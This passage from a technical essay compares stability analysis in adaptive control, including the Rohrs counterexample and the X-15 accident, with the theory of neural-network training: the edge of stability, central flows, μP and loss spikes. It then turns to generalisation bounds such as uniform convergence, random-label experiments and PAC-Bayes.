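Around 1980 theorists proved that several adaptive controllers remain stable even when the plant's parameters are unknown. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which determines how steeply its response falls at high frequencies. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that nobody knows the relative degree of a physical plant, because the model always leaves out some fast dynamics.

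The test plant looks like a single lag with the response 2/(s+1), but it also contains a fast, heavily damped component that the controller's designer has ignored. The controller's input to the plant is k_r times the command plus k_y times the measured output, and it adjusts both gains so that the closed loop imitates the response 3/(s+3). A single lag would remain stable under any amount of negative feedback, but the ignored component adds enough delay that a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second comes out of the plant inverted, and the actual loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

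When the command contained a sine wave at that frequency, the gains and the output grew until the loop became unstable. A command at 8 radians per second caused no trouble, but a disturbance of the measured output at the same frequency eventually did, and so did a constant disturbance. The constant case is the easiest to follow. With the command at zero, the controller treats the whole measured output z as error and lowers k_y at the rate z². Since a square cannot be negative, k_y can only fall. For a disturbance of 3, the output settles near

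z = 3/(1 − 2k_y),

which shrinks as the feedback grows stronger but never reaches zero. The loop looks better and better as it approaches the limit. Starting from −0.65, as in the simulation, k_y would take about 800 seconds to reach −17. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours. A short test would not reveal the problem.

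Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the existing adaptive control algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. Their paper provoked years of argument. In the 1985 journal version, they accepted the algorithms where a "safety net", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable, can guarantee stability.

Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it as one of several deficiencies that can be explained and remedied. He also argues that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so changing the controller based on the model may cause instability. The counterexample fits this argument, because the single lag models the plant well when k_y is −1 but very poorly when it is −17.

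Karl Åström made a related criticism in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. Under a constant command, the gains can rest anywhere along a line, and disturbances push them along it, as in bursting. Adding a sine wave to the command leaves a single resting point, whose stability depends on the wave's frequency. Åström therefore advised engineers, "don't fit a model to bad data". They should monitor the signals, and add a test signal or stop adapting when the data are poor. This advice does not fully answer the objection, because a designer can choose the commands but not the disturbances, and Rohrs and colleagues warn that even with sufficiently varied signals, a controller may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

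Later designs limit the gains or pull them back. In the constant-disturbance example, a leak that returns k_y towards zero at a rate of 0.1 times its value would stop the drift at −2.5. *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* reports that several such modifications stabilise the Rohrs plant, but give up exact tracking and do not remove every problem if the nature of the uncertainty is unknown. In one of its examples, an added delay of 0.002 seconds made the standard controller unstable, while the modified one tolerated about 0.28 seconds. This tolerance came with a large steady error, since the output settled at 1.5 instead of 1.

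### The loss of an X-15

On 15 November 1967 an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The system, Honeywell's MH-96, raised its gain until it detected the start of an oscillation, then lowered it. This kept the aircraft responsive at very different speeds and altitudes, but also kept the gain close to the stability limit. According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky), pilots generally rated this X-15 at least as highly as the two with conventional systems.

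In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the start of the accident to electrical arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for high-altitude conditions, not to the MH-96 adaptive system. The arcing began a minute after launch and left the pilot without reliable control. Ground controllers saw signs of malfunction but kept telling him that the flight looked good, and about three minutes after the arcing began he reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up. Barshi and colleagues blame the loads from these oscillations for the breakup. They add that the MH-96 was known to oscillate at or near maximum gain, and that the pilot could probably have prevented the oscillations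 by disengaging it when he took manual control.

Shorter accounts simplify this sequence. NASA's summary attributes the final oscillation to the adaptive system, which agrees with the longer analysis. Nguyen correctly writes that the instability of adaptive control contributed to the crash, though it was not the original cause. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) describes the control system's behaviour alongside electrical and instrument failures and oversights in the design of the pilot's displays.

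Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15's accident flight with a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the X-15's MH-96 controller, the simulated aircraft spun and crashed. With a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability, it completed its mission. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. They assumed the 80 per cent loss to represent the electrical fault, without flight data from the accident, and designed the new controller to handle a loss of exactly this kind. The simulated aircraft with the MH-96 also never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one did. Their point that the MH-96 had no analytical proof of stability is better supported.

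### Does this record answer the engineers' complaint?

None of these failures refuted a theorem. Doyle's controller did not measure the full state, and the Rohrs plant violated an assumption of the stability proofs. The MIT rule and the MH-96 went into use without a general proof of stability, and the theory that could have exposed their weaknesses came decades later.

Defenders of deep learning can fairly say that control engineers have also relied on systems they could not analyse, including one that carried people to the edge of space. Control engineering has been less rigorous in practice than its textbooks suggest, and neural networks may be at an earlier stage of the same history. This weakens any argument that engineers never use a method before they understand it.

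The same record helps explain why control engineers complain about deep learning. The Rohrs controller appeared to improve while it drifted towards instability, and adaptive controllers ran smoothly between bursts, so engineers who know these cases have good reason to distrust a long run of successful operation as evidence of safety. They also know that explicit assumptions made repairs possible. Rohrs and colleagues could identify the assumption in the stability proofs that physical plants violate, and others could add a leak, a test signal or a backup controller to deal with it. A short calculation gave Doyle the gain error at which an optimal design fails. When a pedestrian detector misses someone, its engineers can check whether the road resembled the training data, but they have no formula for how large a difference the network should have tolerated.

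## Why does the stability analysis of a filter not carry over to training a network?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by the same rule as LMS, with a network in place of the weighted sum. An engineer might therefore expect to calculate the largest safe step size from the input statistics, as for a filter. But that calculation relies on four properties of the filter:

- The output is linear in the weights, so doubling every weight doubles the output.
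- The loss is the squared error, which makes it a quadratic function of the weights.
- The curvature of the loss is the input correlation matrix R. It depends only on the inputs, so it is the same wherever the weights are.
- The loss has a single minimum, so the distance from that minimum measures progress.

A network with two weights already lacks all four. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b, and should output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is not quadratic in the weights because it contains the term ½a²b². Doubling both weights quadruples the output. Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the largest curvature at such a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the weights 1 and 1 but about 16 for 4 and 0.25. The step size must stay below 1 near the first pair and below about 0.12 near the second, although both networks give the same output for the same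 input. A one-weight filter on these data has a curvature of 1 everywhere and a step-size limit of 2.

A linear filter with too large a step diverges forever, but the network can recover. With a step size of 0.2 and starting weights of 4 and 0.26, the network's error changes sign at each step and initially more than doubles, and the loss rises from 0.0008 to about 17 in seven steps. On the eighth step the loss falls to 0.01, and the weights then settle near 0.73 and 1.38, where the curvature is only 2.4. This happens because each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²e², where η is the step size and e is the current error. The large errors made the two weights more equal, which lowered the curvature until the step size was safe.

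Most networks that classify images or text also use the cross-entropy loss instead of the squared error. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network assigns to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no question, its curvature with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The loss alone therefore makes the curvature change as the network learns.

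### A worst-case guarantee that holds only nearby

Hassibi and colleagues tried to extend their worst-case guarantee for LMS to backpropagation. They again assumed that the desired outputs come from some true set of weights w° plus a disturbance. The network's output at w° equals its output at the current weights plus a linear correction and a remainder that depends on second derivatives. Treating the remainder as part of the disturbance makes the problem linear, so the LMS proof applies. The energy of the linearised prediction errors then never exceeds the combined energy of the starting error and the enlarged disturbance.

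The remainder is a problem because it depends on how wrong the weights are, which is what the guarantee was meant to limit. Suppose the true weights of the small network are 1 and 1. At 0.9 and 0.9, the output is 0.81, and the linear correction supplies 0.18 of the missing 0.19, leaving a remainder of 0.01. At 0 and 0, the linear correction is zero, so the remainder is 1. The gradient is also zero, so the weights never move, and the energy of the errors grows with every sample even without any disturbance.

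Hassibi and colleagues therefore proved a local result. If the weights start close enough to w°, the disturbances are small enough and the data vary enough, the ratio of error energy to disturbance energy stays as close to 1 as desired. The theorem establishes that a close enough starting distance exists but doesn't give its size. If the weights start farther away, they note, backpropagation may get stuck in a local minimum, and the ratio can become arbitrarily large.

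Even the condition on the step size is harder to check for backpropagation than for LMS. The limit for LMS depends on the power of the inputs, which an engineer can measure beforehand, while the limit for backpropagation depends on the gradients of the network's output at weights that training has not yet reached. Hassibi and colleagues also thought their result applied best to data that arrive in real time, as in noise cancellation, and less well to pattern recognition, where engineers train repeatedly on the same stored data.

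### Optimisers as feedback loops

*Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Lessard, Recht and Packard, 2014) applies control theory to a whole class of losses at once. It treats an optimiser as a feedback loop with two parts. One is a linear part that stores past weights and applies the step size, and the other is the gradient of the loss, which maps the current weights to a direction. Since the gradient is the difficult part, the paper replaces it with an inequality that it satisfies, much as the small-gain theorem replaces an unknown component with its largest gain. A computer then searches for a Lyapunov function that works for every gradient satisfying the inequality. A typical search takes less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

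In its main form, the inequality requires the curvature to lie between two positive numbers, m and L. For the heavy-ball method, which adds β times the previous step to each new one, Lessard and colleagues could not certify convergence when L was more than 18 times m. This led them to construct a function of one variable, with L equal to 25 times m, on which the method never reaches the minimum. Recht described this failure in the interview with Beyer.

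Heavy-ball settings that are optimal for quadratics can fail to converge on another function with the same range of curvatures. One such function has a gradient of 25x below x = 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2. Its only minimum is at zero, and its curvature is always either 1 or 25. For quadratics with curvatures in this range, the best heavy-ball settings are a step size of 1/9 and a momentum coefficient β of 4/9. With these settings, the error on such quadratics eventually shrinks by about a third per step, compared with 8 per cent for plain gradient descent at its best. On the function above, the same settings can make the method cycle through 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12 forever, and runs that start near the cycle converge to it.

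With these settings, the method converges for every fixed curvature between 1 and 25, and it fails only because the curvature changes as x moves. Better tuning doesn't solve the problem. *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* (2025) shows that with any settings that keep its speed advantage on quadratics, the method fails to converge on some other function with curvature in the same range.

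Lessard and colleagues also extend the analysis to losses whose curvature can fall to zero, as long as it is never negative and has a finite upper limit. The extension still doesn't cover neural networks, because even the two-weight network violates both conditions. Its curvature is negative in one direction near the origin, and it exceeds any fixed limit if one weight is large enough.

### The edge of stability

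On any quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable under the same condition as LMS, which is that the curvature in every direction must be below 2/η, where η is the step size. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. Near any given set of weights, a network's loss can be approximated by a quadratic whose largest curvature is called the sharpness. This is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Engineers find a network's step size by trial and error. According to Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, researchers generally assumed that a step size that works must keep the sharpness below the limit.

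Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training and found that training can continue even when the sharpness reaches the level at which a filter would diverge. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from all the training examples. In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing swings, as a diverging filter's would, and some 215 steps later the loss jumped. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and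 colleagues call the climb in sharpness "progressive sharpening" and the regime that follows it "the edge of stability".

They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks trained on the 5,000 images, with both squared-error and cross-entropy losses, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. It also appeared in a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on WikiText-2, a small text collection.

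Staying below the limit would have taken many more steps. When the steps are small enough to follow the path of steepest descent closely, the sharpness of a VGG network, one of the standard classifiers, rises from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Stable training would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues also tried the textbook rule of setting the step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness. This lowered the loss at every step but did much worse overall than a fixed step size based on the initial sharpness.

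In another test, they waited until the sharpness had settled at 200 and then cut the step size, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit. The X-15's adaptive controller stayed close to the stability limit by adjusting its own gain, whereas in network training the sharpness moves to the limit even if the step size stays fixed.

The precise rule applies only to full-batch training. In stochastic gradient descent the sharpness does not always settle, and no formula predicts its level, although larger steps and smaller batches tend to lower it. Cohen and colleagues could not explain why progressive sharpening occurs, and they did not claim that sharpness affects the error on new data.

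### Why the swings stop growing

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why training does not diverge. When the weights bounce between the two walls of a valley at a distance x from its floor, their average loss is roughly the loss on the floor plus ½Sx², where S is the sharpness. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so gradient descent also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This movement gets stronger in proportion to x². A quadratic valley is equally wide everywhere, so the effect appears only when the analysis includes third derivatives.

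Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The approximate equations are

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy(t)) x(t) and y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − βx(t)²/2).

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient. With a step size of 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, the sharpness rises by 1 per step while the swings are tiny. When it reaches 210, the swings grow by 10 per cent per step. Once they exceed √(2α/β), which is 0.01, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below 200, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. Damian and colleagues point out that these equations can be turned into the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, in which the two populations rise and fall in turn without either growing forever.

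The account assumes progressive sharpening and also assumes that only one eigenvalue of the Hessian is at the limit. The second assumption can't hold throughout training, because Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the next few eigenvalues also climb to about 2/η and level off. Arora and colleagues have proofs for general smooth losses, but only for two modified procedures, one that divides each gradient by its length and one that trains on the square root of the loss. Both proofs cover very small step sizes and require occasional tiny random perturbations.

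### Predicting the averaged path

The bouncing itself may not matter much if the midpoint of the swings is predictable. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derive an equation for this midpoint, which they call the central flow:

rate of change of w = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Below the stability limit, σ² is zero and the equation describes ordinary descent in infinitely small steps. At the limit, σ² takes the value that holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η. If one eigenvalue is at the limit, σ² is 2α/β. In the example, σ is therefore 0.01, and the swings add ½ × 200 × 0.01² = 0.01 to the average loss. The loss along the central flow falls steadily even while the measured loss goes up and down.

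The central flow closely matched the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks, for gradient descent and for RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. The derivation is informal, and all the training was full-batch, meaning that each step used the whole training set.

The central flow predicts training successfully, but it requires much more information than a filter designer needs for the LMS formulas, which use a few averages of the input signal. To follow the central flow, a computer needs the network, its starting weights and all the training data, and must calculate gradients and curvatures along the entire path. The result explains how a training run behaves, but obtaining it takes more computation than the run itself.

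*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) reduces the computation required. Its three linked equations describe the midpoint of the swings, their direction and their size. The swings grow whenever the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink whenever it is below, so the sharpness settles at the limit without any rule that forces it to. Simulating the model takes about three times as much computation as gradient descent. Marion assumes a smooth loss, neglects some higher-order interactions between the three quantities, and notes that the derivation would not apply to a quadratic. The experiments use full batches, for example to train a small image Transformer on part of CIFAR-10.

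Unlike the central flow, Edge Flow reproduces the spikes in the loss when training first reaches the edge. The smaller the swings are at that moment, the larger the spike. In the example, if the swings start at 0.00000001, the sharpness in the equations of Damian and colleagues overshoots to about 257 before the swings stop it, and the loss jumps by about 0.6. If they start at 0.0001, the sharpness peaks at about 231 and the loss jumps by 0.2. Marion therefore suggests, as one remedy, keeping small swings going from the start.

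Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives the central flow a firmer mathematical basis. Berthier assumes that the loss is a steep valley plus a slope along its floor that is weaker by a factor ε. In a formal calculation, not a proof, the path of gradient descent approaches the central flow as ε approaches zero, provided that the limiting path stays within the stable region. For ε = 0.0001, the weights switch sides of the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over roughly 100 steps, and the midpoint between the two sides drifts along the valley over roughly 10,000. The examples have two to five parameters. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive central flows for the heavy-ball method and for Adam, the optimiser used in most large training runs, and compare them with runs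 of representative networks.

### What the optimiser contributes

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, use another tool from control engineering. They treat the optimiser as a linear filter that takes in a stream of gradients and puts out a stream of weight changes. Such a filter has a transfer function Q(z), which describes how it treats signals of different frequencies. Along a direction of curvature S, the training loop is stable as long as every solution z of

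z − 1 + ηS Q(z) = 0

has a magnitude below 1. For the heavy-ball method Q(z) = 1/(1 − β/z), and as S increases, a solution first reaches magnitude 1 at z = −1, where the swings alternate without dying out. Putting z = −1 into the equation gives S = (2 + 2β)/η. With a step size of 0.01 and β = 0.9 the limit is 380, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that the sharpness of heavy-ball runs levels off at this value.

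Heavy-ball steps in a steady direction also accumulate, so with β = 0.9 a step size of 0.01 acts like one of 0.1. Lee and Lee trained the same networks with ten optimisers and a wide range of step sizes, and compared runs with the same effective step size. The loss and sharpness curves almost coincided before the edge, and separated only as each optimiser reached its own stability limit. So plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would stop sharpening at 20, while the heavy-ball run with a step size of 0.01 could continue to 380.

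The curve that all the optimisers share differs between architectures, and Lee and Lee compare it to a property of a material. An engineer can calculate an optimiser's limit from its transfer function, but has to measure the architecture's curve by training the network. At small effective step sizes the sharpness fell instead of rising, so even progressive sharpening is not universal. The sweep covered three small networks trained on one data set, CIFAR-10, in batches of 4,096 images, and left out optimisers such as Adam that rescale each parameter separately.

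### Step sizes and spikes in large models

A wide layer needs smaller steps for the same reason a long echo canceller does. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, one update changes 1,000 weights in directions that all move the output the same way, so the output changes ten times as much as it would with 100 inputs. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to compensate, called maximal update parametrisation or μP. It sets each layer's initial weights and step size according to its width, so that one update changes the layer's output by about the same amount whatever the width.

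With μP, the best step size for a small model is also close to the best for a wide one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. Engineers still have to find the step size by trial and error, but they can do so on a model small enough to train many times. The theory covers changes in width, while the evidence for changes in depth, batch size or length of training is experimental.

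Under a different scaling, the curvature of an infinitely wide network stays constant during training, which would restore the most important assumption of the LMS analysis. In 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that wider networks sharpen less, but standard networks still sharpened dramatically.

None of this theory predicts the loss spikes in large language-model runs. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) report in *PaLM* that the loss spiked suddenly about 20 times while they trained a Google model with 540 billion parameters, even though they limited the size of the gradients. They restarted from a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. No spike appeared when they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy, so the cause had to be a combination of particular data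 and particular weights.

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the step size. In both, certain internal numbers grow too large, and remedies already used for large models also worked in the small ones. Extrapolating from smaller models sometimes predicted such an instability before it occurred. Edge Flow's explanation of spikes may also be relevant, but its experiments used full batches and small networks, while language models train on a different batch at every step.

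Before a full-batch run, an engineer can now calculate the sharpness at which training will level off, if it gets that far. For a large language model, engineers can use μP and tests on smaller models to choose a step size that will probably work. But how soon the sharpness reaches its limit, how fast the loss falls and when it will spike depend on the architecture and the data in ways that can't be predicted without training. During the run, engineers can estimate the sharpness without computing the full Hessian, since multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient. They also save copies of the weights to limit the damage from unpredicted instability, which is why Rohrs and colleagues wanted a backup controller for adaptive control. In training, that damage is mostly lost computing time.

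## Can a network's error on new data be bounded by proof?

A simple calculation on a set of fresh examples is enough to prove a bound on a trained network's error. Proving a bound from the training data alone is much harder, and most successful proofs cover a simplified version of the network rather than the one an engineer would deploy.

### A bound from fresh examples

Suppose n independent numbers between 0 and 1 come from a source whose true average nobody knows. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, the chance that their measured average falls more than t below the true one is at most exp(−2nt²). For a classifier, each number is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Setting the chance equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

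true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. A pedestrian detector that is wrong on 5 per cent of 10,000 new photographs therefore has a true error of at most 6.2 per cent, at that confidence. The usual margin for such a test, about 0.4 points, is narrower because it uses the fact that mistakes are rare, whereas Hoeffding's formula holds for any error rate. Reducing the chance that the bound is wrong from one in 20 to one in a billion raises the term only to 3.2 points, but halving the term at the same confidence takes four times as many photographs.

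Like the usual margin, the formula requires that the photographs be independent and come from the right source, and that nobody adjust the detector in response to the results. It doesn't depend on the network's design, so it doesn't help a designer decide which network to build or how to improve one.

### From one network to many

Now suppose an engineer tests 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 photographs and keeps the best. Any of them might owe its score to luck, so the chance of being misled is up to 1,000 times as large. Dividing δ by 1,000 compensates for this and raises the term from 1.2 to 2.2 points. For N candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them satisfies

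true error − measured error ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Training also chooses among candidate networks by their error on the training examples. If every candidate's training error is close to its true error, this holds for whichever one training picks. Theorists call this property uniform convergence, and for decades it was the main tool for bounding the generalisation gap.

A classifier with 16 parameters of 16 bits each has 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, and with 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap between its training error and its error on new data is about 0.04. A network with a million such parameters has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, and the same number of examples gives a bound of about 10.5. This bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 550 million examples.

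The formula can also give candidates unequal weight. The engineer fixes in advance a code that describes some networks in fewer bits than others, then replaces ln N with the length of the chosen network's description in bits, times ln 2. With 50,000 examples, bounding the gap at 0.1 requires a description of at most about 1,440 bits, or 90 parameters of 16 bits each.

Counting candidates fails if the parameters can take infinitely many values. Theorists then often use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways. But any four points have some labelling that no line can produce. At the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC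 dimension of these lines is therefore 3.

The generalisation gap is small if the number of examples, n, is many times the VC dimension. For networks with the usual kind of unit, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) quotes a bound that grows as depth × width/√n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this is about 21 for five layers of 1,024 units and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The bound is valid, but it rises as the network grows, whereas the measured error of large networks often falls with size.

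### Training on random labels

Training might still reach only a small, simple part of this enormous set of networks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by replacing the labels of the training images with random ones. A photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture could help to predict that label. They left the images, the networks and the training settings unchanged.

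The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a network that guesses would be right 10 per cent of the time. They had switched off all the usual measures against overfitting.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
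| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

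These results show that a bound is too loose to be useful if it depends only on the type of network, the training procedure and the number of examples. For the small Inception network, such a bound must be at least 0.90 to be valid for the random labels, so it is also at least 0.90 for the true labels, where the actual gap is 0.14. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training reached only a simple set of networks, the gap would be small, and the random labels would have caused a high training error.

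Zhang and colleagues conclude that VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the strictest form of algorithmic stability can't explain why these networks generalise. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels, and it is close to its maximum here. The strictest form of stability ignores the labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples, where d is the number of inputs. For the CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, that is 102,352 weights.

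Penalties on large weights and similar measures don't solve the puzzle either. The small Inception network reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy on true labels without random cropping of the images or a weight penalty, and 89.05 per cent with both, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on them. On ImageNet the measures raised accuracy more, from 59.8 to 77.8 per cent, but a network trained with two of them still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels. AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when the weight penalty was on.

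The experiments do not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or the trained weights, since the network that memorised random labels may differ measurably from the one trained on the true labels. The size of the weights was an obvious measure to try, but smaller weights do not always mean lower error. When Zhang and colleagues applied a linear method to MNIST, preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, while the length of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390.

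### When more data makes the bound worse

After 2016, theorists published many bounds based on the trained weights. A typical bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, then multiplies the product by the distance the weights moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether such bounds shrink as the training set grows, as the actual error does.

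They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every example, and stopped when a network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, where n is the number of training images, while two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raise the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds grew because training on more images moved the weights farther and made the layers stretch their inputs more. They scaled better with n when the batches were larger. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), considers whether bumps in the networks' outputs around the training examples might be the cause, but reports no strong evidence for this.

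Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear classifier for which no bound based on uniform convergence can work. Each input has a short part that determines the label and a very long part that is pure noise. A single pass of gradient descent produces the classifier's weights, which are the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1.

With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the short part adds 4 to the score for the correct label of every input. On a new input, the noise adds a random amount of typical size 1, so the classifier is wrong only about 4 times in 100,000. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 because the weights contain that example's noise. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes its contribution to −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong.

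The reversed data set is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound has to hold for nearly all data sets at once, and for every classifier that training could produce from any of them. It can exclude a small share of data sets, but excluding one from every such pair would exclude half of them. The bound must therefore cover a classifier that has almost no true error but gets every example in an ordinary data set wrong, so it can't be much below 1. This is true even if the only candidates are classifiers that training produces and that have tiny true error.

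Nagarajan and Kolter proved the result for this classifier and for an infinitely wide network with an unusual activation function. For a more standard network, their argument rests partly on an experiment. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every point in this new data set, although its test error was small.

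The result concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can lie from the true error in either direction, although the paper shows that the usual one-sided PAC-Bayes bounds, described below, also become nearly vacuous in these examples. The result does not cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights, and a modified classifier can still have a good bound. For instance, if the engineer sets all the noise weights to zero, few parameters remain and the bound is small. It is a conjecture that deep networks in general behave like the examples.

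Later accounts sometimes claim more. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) credits the 2019 paper with a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning. The survey covers bounds that shrink the set to the weights the optimiser passes through during training. These bounds combine a measure of how spread out those weights are with a measure of how strongly they depend on the training data. Nobody can compute the second measure for practical optimisers, so the newest versions assume algorithmic stability instead.

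### Bounds for randomised networks

PAC-Bayes bounds, whose name combines "probably approximately correct" with Bayesian statistics, apply to a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a distribution over weights called the prior, for example bell curves around the starting weights. Training produces a second distribution, the posterior, such as bell curves around the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error of a network drawn from the posterior exceeds its average training error by at most

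√((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If both use bell curves of width s, a weight that moves by a distance c contributes c²/(2s²).

Suppose training changes each of a million weights by 0.01. If s is 0.1, KL is 5,000, and with 50,000 examples the bound on the gap is 0.22. If s is 0.01, KL is 500,000 and the bound is 2.2, which is vacuous. The number of parameters matters less here than whether the network still works when noise ten times larger than the change from training is added to every weight.

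In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They searched for a posterior that minimised the bound, so their guarantee covers a randomised network further optimised for this purpose. It doesn't cover the network an engineer gets from ordinary training.

### Bounds for compressed language models

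Compression bounds again use the description length of a single network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) applied them to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is measured in average bits per token. A loss of 4 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 1 in 16, and assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

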